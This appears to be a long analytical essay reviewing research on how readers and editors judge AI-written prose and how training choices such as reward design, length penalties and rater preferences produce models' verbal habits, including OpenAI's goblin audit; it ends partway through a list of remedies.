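Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to prose from prompted models, while general readers slightly preferred the models' prose. Both groups preferred fine-tuned models' prose to human prose.

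Odds ratios make these preferences look larger than they are. The researchers describe the trained writers' ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but those writers chose the human passage only about two and a half to three times as often as the model's. Their preference for the fine-tuned model's writing is also modest, with a 95% interval from about 52% to 63%.

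A companion paper, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports a higher figure. Experts preferred human writing to the prompted models' writing in 82.7% of cases. That matches 124 of the 150 pairs, so the percentage may be based on the majority verdict on each pair instead of each reader's choice.

The general readers hardly agreed with one another about which prompted passage was better written. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the trained writers scored 0.41. At those levels, two general readers would pick the same passage roughly 55% of the time, and two trained writers roughly 77%. Most pairs of passages must have split the general readers almost evenly, so their 57% preference for machine prose shows a slight lean rather than a shared taste.

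The comparison was also narrow, because the writers had to imitate another author, which is a different skill from writing well in their own voice. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the instructions gave the writers only 20 passages. The fine-tuned models produced only 30 passages, and each was compared with three human ones, so an unusually good machine passage counted three times.

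### What changed after fine-tuning

Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more machine-like. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link, and the three style features the researchers measured, including cliché density, together accounted for about 25%. Clichés were therefore part of what put these readers off, but most of the effect came from something the researchers didn't measure.

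Readers also had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the meaning. The two groups were partly judging different things, so a reader who wants an easy passage can reasonably choose the prompted model's if it is easier to read.

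Twenty-one of the writers later learned from the researchers that they had preferred machine-written passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their expertise. Some also began to judge writing less by its words and more by the process and intention behind it. A blind comparison can't measure quality by that standard, because it hides the process.

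### Poems, a newspaper quiz and practical prose

Porter and Machery (2024) found a similar result for poetry, which was widely covered in the press. They had ChatGPT-3.5 imitate ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. When 696 people, most of whom rarely read poetry, rated ten of the poems for overall quality on a seven-point scale, they scored ChatGPT's about one point higher than the poets'. Porter and Machery suggest that the participants preferred ChatGPT's poems because they found them easier to understand.

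Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read the whole collection and found no original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's poems, with one arguable exception. One imitation of Ginsberg calls art a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope". Nearly all of ChatGPT's poems use a regular metre and simple rhymes. Davis could sort about 88% of the collection correctly by attributing to ChatGPT every Shakespearean sonnet, single couplet and set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. Davis also notes that the human poems were rather difficult, and that these readers might have liked Kipling or Frost more.

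ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, but readers in newer comparisons also slightly prefer machine text. In a New York Times quiz from March 2026, more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's, according to Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon. The journalists asked AI to choose a piece of strong writing and then produce its own version in its own voice, according to the newspaper's description, which Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer* reproduces. Because the AI started with a good writer's material, the quiz tests wording fairly directly but doesn't test whether AI can come up with good material itself. Other passages might also have given a different result, even with this many readers.

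Readers have also compared human and machine versions of practical writing. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the real titles of 50 medical papers with machine-written ones and chose the machine's 61.8% of the time. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* tested messages to people trying to lose weight. In its second round, readers rated the human messages only 0.15 standard deviations more helpful, and they took half of the machine's messages for human ones. Titles and short messages leave little room for padding or long runs of dense sentences, so we can learn little about reports from these results.

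### When readers see the label

Blind tests matter because readers rate the same text lower when they are told AI wrote it. Porter and Machery told some participants that a human poet had written all the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them. According to a press release from Nature Asia, those who thought the poems came from AI gave lower scores on 13 qualities, regardless of who had written them.

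Labeling a poem as AI-written rather than human-written lowered its overall quality rating by about 0.8 points. That is nearly as much as the one point the AI poems gained from the text itself. The same people could therefore say in a survey that they dislike AI poetry and prefer it in a blind test, and both results could be correct.

Labeling a passage as AI-written could lower its ratings because readers are prejudiced against AI writing, or because they stop looking for meaning in an odd phrase once they learn that a model wrote it. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon also leave open whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned passages if they knew a model wrote them.

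### What editors mark as wrong

A preference shows which passage someone liked better, but not which phrases were at fault. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu paid 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 machine-written paragraphs, mostly fiction, with an average length of 205 words. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and their instructions already told them to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The writers still made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and sorted them into seven categories:

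| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense | 17% together |

About 70% of the edits that weren't deletions changed the phrasing but kept roughly the same meaning, according to an automatic similarity score. For example, one writer replaced a sentence about a woman glancing down a hallway and suddenly noticing the quiet with "It was eerily quiet for a Tuesday evening". The researchers admit that their cut-off between keeping and changing the meaning is fuzzy.

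The edits also suggest that the writers often, but not always, saw phrases typical of models as faults. Phrases like "a mix of pride and ..." and "a sense of wonder and ..." were more common in the models' paragraphs than in published writing, and the writers edited them 54% of the time.

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others about 6, and the overlap between the words they marked was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. They sometimes objected to the same words for different reasons. All three marked a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché, and the third called it unnecessary exposition.

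The study didn't include human-written paragraphs for comparison, and a professional editor would find plenty to change in those too. The eight writers whose comments led to the seven categories also knew that models had written the paragraphs, which may have made them harsher.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied news articles and short answers to search queries, and included human-written articles. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI content. The researchers asked 19 specialists, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what they meant by it, and grouped the answers into three themes:

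- Usefulness covers whether the text is relevant and how much it says for its length.
- Information quality covers factual errors and bias.
- Style covers repetition and stock structures, coherence, and tone, which includes unnatural or wordy phrasing.

Three professional copy-editors then judged whether each text was slop and marked the passages that had these faults. They agreed fairly well about where the problems were, with overlaps of 0.64 to 0.80 between pairs of editors. But they hardly agreed about which texts were slop. The two editors with the highest overlap had an agreement score of −0.12 on the overall verdict, slightly worse than chance. (Such scores tend to come out low when one verdict is much rarer, and the editors called only about a third of texts slop, but a measure that allows for this also showed poor agreement.)

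Editors can therefore agree that a phrase is bad and still disagree about whether it spoils the text. The faults that spoil a text also depend on what kind of text it is. For news articles, irrelevance, thin content, bias, incoherence and poor tone all predicted the verdict. For short answers, factual errors and bad structure mattered most, so a fault in the wording may be a minor problem when the answer is wrong.

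Models are a poor substitute for these judges. GPT-5, given the same guide as the editors, called 8% of the texts slop. The editors called 34% slop, and GPT-5's verdicts matched theirs little better than chance. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rated stories written by humans and machines on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. The model strongly favoured the machine-written stories, and its scores differed significantly from the people's on all 11 qualities. A developer who relied on such scores could think a model's prose was improving when human readers saw no improvement.

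### How frequent users recognise machine text

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes an experiment in which five frequent chatbot users judged whether articles were written by people or machines, and together misjudged only one in 300. In the first batch of 60 articles, these five caught 92.7% of the machine-written ones on average and mistook about 4% of the human-written ones for machine-written. Four people with little chatbot experience caught 56.7% and mistook about 52%, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

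The inexperienced readers mistakenly treated any fancy word as a sign of machine writing. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, but the models' writing was more grammatical. The frequent users knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed other habits, such as vaguely optimistic endings and using "notes" or "explains" instead of "says".

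This skill partly depends on knowing a particular model. One frequent user who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude mistook 30% of the human-written articles in the Claude batch for AI writing, after making no such mistakes in the GPT-4o batch. Another caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none of those it wrote after the researchers told it to sound more human. The group's majority vote was still accurate because the others noticed different clues. These models all date from 2024, and later ones have different tells, which today's frequent users would need to learn.

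Russell and colleagues asked people whether a human or a machine wrote each article, not which one they would rather read. Readers can recognise a habit without disliking it, although they often gave "formulaic" writing as a reason for suspecting a machine.

### The cheap-tricks explanation

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tries to explain why experienced readers dislike phrases that others enjoy. He builds on a post in which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained about "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab attention at once, in fiction by DeepSeek's R1 model. In one example, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor like liquid amber.

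Alexander argues that a model with limited ability, under pressure to please raters with little literary training, will learn tricks that are easy to produce and work at first sight. It can memorise a few dozen impressive words, such as "echo" and "whisper", and attach something abstract to something concrete. Alexander also argues that people tire of these tricks after seeing them often. Alexander's own parody, "Her lips were the whispering echo of a granite conundrum", sounds literary until the reader notices that it means nothing.

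The imitation experiment supports part of this. General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' prose, while trained writers strongly disliked it, partly because of its clichés. After fine-tuning removed many of the model's quirks, its share of general readers' votes rose from 57% to 70%, which suggests that showy phrases weren't why they liked its passages. Fine-tuning changed other things too, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the reasons these readers gave, which were mostly about ease and clarity.

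Limited ability can't fully explain the weak phrasing either. GPT-4o was the same size before and after fine-tuning, yet afterwards trained writers chose its passages more often than not, so it was evidently capable of better phrasing than it produced from instructions alone. This suggests that the later training that turns a base model into an assistant is part of the cause, although the fine-tuned versions also had a much narrower job, which could explain some of the improvement.

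The explanation works better for poetry. Regular rhyme is easy to produce and easy to enjoy, and Alexander mentions rhyming "love" with "dove" as a typical gimmick. The people who preferred ChatGPT's poems rarely read poetry, so they had little chance to tire of such rhymes. But Porter and Machery found that people with more experience of poetry were no better at telling the two kinds of poem apart.

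The claim that people tire of the tricks has the least evidence. Trained writers have read more fiction than most people, but not necessarily more machine prose, so their dislike of it could come from their education rather than from tiring of the tricks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow ordinary readers for weeks and see whether their preference for machine passages declined.

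### Whose taste should count

Alexander doubts that experts' taste deserves special authority. If critics reject every trick that most people enjoy, only a few artists can please those critics, and everyone else has to live with work they find ugly. Alexander also doubts that experts get more pleasure from sophisticated art, noting that a toddler's delight in a song called "Choo Choo Train" seems greater than any adult's delight in art.

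Marginal Revolution's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), a short blog post, similarly argues that readers' poor taste does little to weaken Porter and Machery's result. Davis considers Whitman's poem incomparably better than the machine's imitation, but accepts that preferring the cheerful, shallow one may be perfectly reasonable.

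Such disagreements are much older than language models. Davis describes a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Some praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes, and one felt only disgust at a sonnet by John Donne.

A style that experts call a machine habit may also be one that people worked hard to learn. Alexander quotes a Kenyan writer whose school taught pupils to impress examiners with a wide vocabulary, for example by writing "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Readers now accuse people with this education of sounding like ChatGPT. An editor who marks down such phrases is judging one community's writing by another community's taste.

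The trained writers agree with one another much more often than general readers do, and they can point to the words that led to their choice. Both are advantages in a judge, but the writers may agree because they attended similar programmes. Their standard also applies mainly to fiction. A programmer who has to act on a bug report is a better judge of its wording than a novelist, and may want the plain exposition that a novelist would cut.

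### One passage compared with a day's reading

People who chose the better-written of two passages in the imitation experiment read at most 900 words, or less than four minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Other experiments used shorter texts. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used passages that averaged 65 words, and its 38 participants spent about 21 seconds on each. They tended to prefer the passages that made them look back more often. Rereading a sentence or two may be no burden in such a short text, and may even be a sign of interest, but it could be much less welcome to someone who has already read several reports that day.

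A short test also hides repetition. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu found the word "unspoken" in about 15% of the models' paragraphs. A judge who reads one paragraph probably won't see the word, and one who does may think it well chosen, but someone who reads 100 will find it in about 15.

A choice between two passages also combines several judgements. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asks readers to compare scientific texts with versions revised by a model, with separate judgements for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. A reader might find the revised version clearer but trust it less, and a single vote would not show this. It also would not show whether the reader understood the passage or could act on it.

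FlowingData (2026), a blog about statistics and design, notes that the passages in the New York Times quiz were too short to need sustained coherence, and guesses that longer ones would favour human writers for now. Potash (2026), in *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, read an entire self-help book that an early version of Claude wrote in a single conversation, in about 30 pieces of a thousand words each. The prose got worse as the conversation went on. Chapter 2 was coherent but not quite idiomatic. By Chapter 5, the model was writing that expertise "demands engraved understanding, immune from forgetting attritions", and later sentences strung many clauses together.

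Potash could still work out what most of the book meant, but it took hours of slow reading. Newer models may not decline in the same way, though Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges lead these models to compress their prose. A test that used only the opening pages of Potash's book would have missed its most difficult writing.

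## How training produces these habits

Some of models' weak phrasing probably comes from how developers train them, since limited ability doesn't fully explain it. But developers publish few details, and outsiders can rarely repeat the training with one thing changed. In April 2026, however, OpenAI explained how one odd habit had got into its models.

### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

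The mentions of goblins didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced even more of them. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the instructions for one, called Nerdy, included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

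The playful instructions only partly explained the habit, because it kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model wrote to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. If goblins became three times as common in Nerdy answers, for example, they also became about three times as common elsewhere, although they were still much rarer there. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

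1. The reward gives high scores to playful answers.
2. Some of those answers happen to contain "goblin".
3. Training makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, so the model uses the word more often.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for instruction tuning.
5. A model that learns from those examples uses the word even more readily.

GPT-5.5 is an example of what the last two steps can do. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many mentions of these creatures in its instruction-tuning examples, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The raccoon metaphor that ChatGPT offered Eve Fairbanks may have come from the same habit.

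OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered such words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding agent. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

The audit is strong evidence because OpenAI could read the reward's scores and watch the word spread during training. But it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the reward, so it's unclear how much of the rise the reward caused. "Goblin" was also unusually easy to trace because it is a rare word and most cases came from one personality. A habit such as announcing that "this matters" is harder to trace because it appears in answers on every subject and may have several causes.

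### Whether raters like the overused words

OpenAI didn't intend to reward mentions of goblins, but the people who compare answers for RLHF might actually prefer words like "intricate". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considered this explanation along with others, including the choice of algorithm, settings such as temperature, and an association between these words and scientific writing.

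Juzek and Ward went on to test human feedback directly in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They began by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, though the base version used it only once or twice in total, so the exact ratio means little. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

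Meta made the tuned version using human preferences, sample answers and safety training, so this comparison can't show which of them was responsible. Juzek and Ward therefore ran an experiment with human raters. They had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They excluded versions with notorious words such as "delve", which might have put raters off. They recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire people in the Global South for this work.

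Nearly half of the raters failed attention checks, rushed or didn't finish. The others gave 4,039 ratings, and chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time. When that version contained "nuanced", they chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because they had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI.

The small overall preference is only weak evidence that raters like these words. The main test treated every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its estimate against 0% instead of 50%, which would be an even split. Judging by their figures, a preference this far from 50% would arise by chance about one time in eight. The two versions in each pair may also have differed in other ways that affected people's choices.

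Even a 2.4-point preference could have a large effect. In RLHF, the reward model, which predicts raters' choices, usually scores answers so that the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. A preference of 52.4% gives a difference of ln(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.1.

During training, developers usually subtract from this score a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible trade-off multiplies the odds of the preferred wording by:

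*e*^(difference in score / β)

With a hypothetical β of 0.05, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a wording that appeared in 1% of answers would appear in about 6%. A weaker penalty would allow a larger rise. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that reward models may also turn slight patterns in the human choices they learn from into much stronger preferences.

It is also unclear why raters would favour such words. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models, so the models may be speeding up an ordinary change in the language. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' own dialects, but later research hasn't confirmed this. People who skim unfamiliar text may also treat impressive words as a sign of quality, in which case hiring raters from other countries won't help.

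### A preference for typical text

Raters may also prefer familiar wording more generally. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this preference makes models repeat themselves. They asked a model for a joke about coffee five times, and each time it told the same one, about a coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this repetition mode collapse, because the mode of a set of answers is the most common one.

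There is good psychological evidence that people like things they have seen before and tend to think that easily understood statements are true. To look for this bias in ratings, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. They used a base model to calculate how probable each answer was, as a measure of how typical it was, and fitted this formula to the raters' scores for helpfulness:

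reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under the base model)

Raters gave higher scores to more typical answers. The estimate of α, which measures their preference for typical wording, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. It would be 0 if they had no such preference.

*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what this bias does in training with the same kind of penalty β. The ideal result is:

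new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × *e*^(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and has no effect. Training then simply raises each old probability to the power γ, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose that the four words after "the committee" are equally useful in some context:

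| Next word | γ = 1 (no bias) | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rejected | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| declined | 30% | 25% | 7% |
| shelved | 15% | 6% | 0.2% |
| binned | 5% | 1% | almost 0% |

When several answers are otherwise equally good, a small bias can decide between them, and the model then gives the favored answer nearly every time. Requests for jokes and metaphors often have many equally good answers, so the effect should be strongest there.

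The estimate of α may be too high, because two equally correct answers can differ in other ways. A clumsy sentence is less probable and less helpful than a clear one, so a rater who marks it down isn't necessarily biased towards typical text.

The formula is also hard to apply to long answers. It uses the probability of a whole answer, but the test used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, an α of 0.57 in a 200-token answer has only 1/200 of the effect. With β at 0.05, γ would then be about 1.06 rather than 12.4, and the model would lose almost no variety.

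Models lose variety at some point in post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on choices between options that should have been equally likely, and on some prompts they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases one option was over a million times as probable as another. Users can't fix this by raising the temperature, because even at a temperature of 2 that option would still be about 1,000 times as probable. The paper traces the problem to training models to follow instructions. This fits the typicality account but doesn't show that raters' tastes are the cause.

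Typicality could help explain why models keep comparing time to a river, but it can't easily explain why they use "nuanced" so often. The base Llama model hardly ever used that word, and raising probabilities to a power makes rare words rarer. With γ at 2, a word that was 1/100 as likely as its rival becomes 1/10,000 as likely. Something else in training must have made "nuanced" so common.

### Training under a length penalty

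Neither of these preferences explains the dense style that users complained about in 2026, since raters who like familiar text should dislike phrases like "verified red". Clark and colleagues counted difficult constructions in that prose, then ran a second experiment on a possible cause, pressure to use fewer tokens.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. The description might list an act of mailing, "he" as the sender, "a book" as the thing sent and "the kids" as the recipients. The model could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", and a program would accept either. The reward was:

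reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Here λ is the length penalty per token. The researchers tried 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a model's answers with one another. At each step, the model wrote 16 sentences for each of eight events, and a program calculated their rewards. GRPO subtracted the average reward for an event from the reward of each sentence about it, then made every token in the above-average sentences more likely and every token in the others less likely.

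For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the model writes four correct sentences. Two use 8 tokens, and two include an optional "that" and use 9. The short sentences earn a reward of 0.2 each and the long ones 0.1, so the average is 0.15. Subtracting the average gives the short sentences +0.05 and the long ones −0.05, so the next update makes "that" less likely, even without an instruction to omit it.

The usual version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn +0.05 and −0.05 into +1 and −1. Clark and colleagues left out this step because it magnifies tiny differences in length when every answer is correct. A developer who combined the division with a length penalty could therefore put much more pressure on wording.

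### What KL regularisation does

In half of the runs, Clark and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from its original probabilities. This is called KL regularisation, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

The new probability of each possible output is *p*, and its old probability is *q*. If the model used "that" half the time before training and still does, the KL divergence is 0. If it now uses "that" only 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. Training subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, which penalizes the model for dropping "that" altogether.

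For two correct sentences that differ by one token, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the shorter one by *e*^(λ/β). The regularised runs used a β of 0.04. By this formula, a model that started at 50% would eventually choose the shorter sentence 56% of the time with the smallest penalty, 68% with the middle one and 92% with the largest. If β is 0, there is no trade-off, and the preference can keep growing as long as training lasts.

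Without KL regularisation, the model chose the shorter version over 98% of the time in both "that" constructions it was trained on, with every length penalty tested. With regularisation, the preference rose more gradually. People vary more, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

Clark and colleagues also tested constructions that they had left out of the training:

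| Shorter version | Longer version | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **In training** | | |
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | More short versions |
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | More short versions |
| **Similar, not in training** | | |
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | More short versions |
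| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | More short versions |
| **Unrelated, not in training** | | |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | More short versions, but only without KL regularisation |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | None |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | None |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | None to speak of, since the model already preferred the short version |

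The model had learned to drop "that" in new places, but it had not learned a general rule to be brief. It still wrote "in order to", though "to" is two tokens shorter.

In the runs with neither a length penalty nor KL regularisation, the preference for the shorter version ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random numbers used in training. So a reward for correctness alone could leave the model with a fixed habit, but which habit it was depended on chance. This might be one reason why models from different companies have different tells, although nobody has tested it.

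This experiment provides causal evidence, because the researchers changed the length penalty and kept the rest of the training the same. But it covers one small model that wrote single sentences, and the shorter versions are easy to read. Dropping "that" is a much milder change than writing "verified red". Outsiders also don't know what length penalties, if any, Anthropic and OpenAI use, so the experiment shows that such a penalty can compress a model's wording, but not that one produced Claudish.

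### Writing for other models

In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained where Claudish came from and why Opus 4.6 had been the company's last model to write well (IT之家, *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差*, 2026). He said that training for later models concentrated more on mathematics and code. It also included a lot of practice at writing technical explanations for other AI models, which he considers the main source of the style.

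Language models can process far more of a text at once than people can, and they can use subtler clues. Suppose one model writes a bug report and is rewarded if a second model uses it to fix the bug. A report that mentions twelve facts in two sentences might score very well because the second model can use all of them, though a human reader would probably lose track after a few.

This explanation doesn't require a length penalty, because training rewards the dense report for being useful to its reader. It predicts that a model should understand Claudish about as well as plain English, but that people should understand it much less well. Researchers could test this by giving models and people the same reports and questions.

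Kernion says that some rewards improve explanations for AI models and others improve them for people, so more training on mathematics and code has to come with more reward for explanations that people can follow. Kernion thinks Anthropic found a better balance for Opus 5.5 but doesn't claim that the model writes better than Opus 4.6. Graphite's word counts also suggest that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5.

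Kernion knows how Anthropic trains Claude, so this testimony deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But the evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the rewards from the other changes between the two models.

### Reasoning that leaks into answers

The computer scientist Peter Henderson and others favour a different explanation, that the language a model uses when reasoning carries over into its answers. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing encourages the model to keep its reasoning readable.

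The LessWrong discussion *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes a very strange phrase from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One contributor doubts that o3 learned to write like this to save tokens, since an efficient writer wouldn't repeat "disclaim". The contributor suspects that the model's language drifted because nothing rewarded a human style.

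The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit from one could easily appear in the other. The habit of mentioning goblins spread in a similar way in OpenAI's models, from answers written with the Nerdy instructions to answers written without them. A report that calls a test "verified red" resembles a note a programmer might write to themselves while working.

The best evidence from open models fits this account but doesn't prove it. In Clark and colleagues' counts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 wrote much more unusually than the version trained only to follow instructions. But the two versions were also trained differently in other ways, so the answers might have changed even if nothing carried over from the reasoning.

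The small Qwen model wrote a single sentence with no reasoning before it, and the length penalty still changed its wording, so leakage isn't necessary for compression. In a larger model, a penalty could also compress the reasoning first, and the compressed style could then spread to the answers.

Researchers could test whether the style of a model's reasoning spreads to its answers by training two copies in the same way, except that one is penalized for the length of its reasoning but not of its answers. If that copy's answers also became denser, the style must have spread from the reasoning. Turning off the reasoning in a finished model would be a weaker test, because the model may have already learned the habit.

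### Opposite faults from opposite rewards

People who rate answers tend to prefer longer ones. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes models' wordiness to biases in the preference data. Clark and colleagues cite research showing that training on human feedback rewards length, so they think compression is more likely to come from verifiable rewards, which don't involve human readers.

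Both kinds of reward can fail. In an invented example, a model can report the same bug in three correct ways. Raters add 0.005 to an answer's score for each word, while a program that checks the answer subtracts 0.005 per word to save computing costs.

| Version | Words | Raters' score | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Plain | 25 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Padded | 60 | 1.30 | 0.70 |

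The raters score the padded version highest and the program scores the dense one highest, though most readers would probably want the plain version.

But a verifiable reward doesn't have to penalise length. When Clark and colleagues set the length penalty to 0, their model had no consistent tendency towards short wording, even though a program was still checking its sentences. So replacing human raters with a program isn't enough to produce compression. Something else must favour short wording, such as a length penalty, a limit on how much text the model can process at once, or a reward for informing another model.

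Developers now often train the same model with both kinds of reward, and the two faults don't have to cancel out. The model could learn from raters to add an introduction and a closing summary, and from coding tasks to compress the explanation in between. A reader could reasonably call the resulting text both dense and meandering, as one programmer did.

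## Whether prompts, editing or retraining improve the wording

In several experiments, outside researchers have removed particular verbal habits from existing models, in one case with a single line of instruction. This contradicts Jadhav's argument that, because these habits come from training, only a new model can change them. There is much less evidence that removing the habits made the prose better to read.

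### How often Claude writes "not X but Y"

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Federico Boggia tried five remedies for language models' well-known habit of correcting a statement to replace it with a grander one. Boggia first counted patterns such as "not X, but Y" and "Not X. Y" in English texts by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and in human writing. The prompts never mentioned the pattern.

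| Kind of text | People, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Promotional text | no data | 26.4 | |

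Only the overuse in speeches and the underuse in informal answers were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after correcting for tests on seven kinds of text. The human speeches are also old, and include some by Lincoln and Jefferson.

The counting program may distort the ratios even more. Two people checked an Italian version by hand and found that it was right about 82% of the phrases it flagged in models' text but only 17% of those in human text, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrast. If the English program makes the same mistakes, the true rates in speeches would be about 27 for Claude and 2.5 for people, an elevenfold difference. In informal answers they would be 1.1 and 1.4, and Claude's underuse would almost disappear. These estimates are rough because they ignore the corrections that the program misses and rely on only 26 passages by models.

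### Five remedies

Boggia tested the remedies in Italian, on speeches, promotional texts and arguments:

- **Instruction.** One added line told the Claude models to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. The rate fell by 72% in speeches, 70% in arguments and 48% in promotional texts, though the last fall was not significant.
- **Best of six.** A program counted the pattern in six drafts and kept the draft with the fewest. The rate fell from 59.9 to 20.9.
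- **Rewriting.** A second request asked for the draft in affirmative form. The rate fell to 0.
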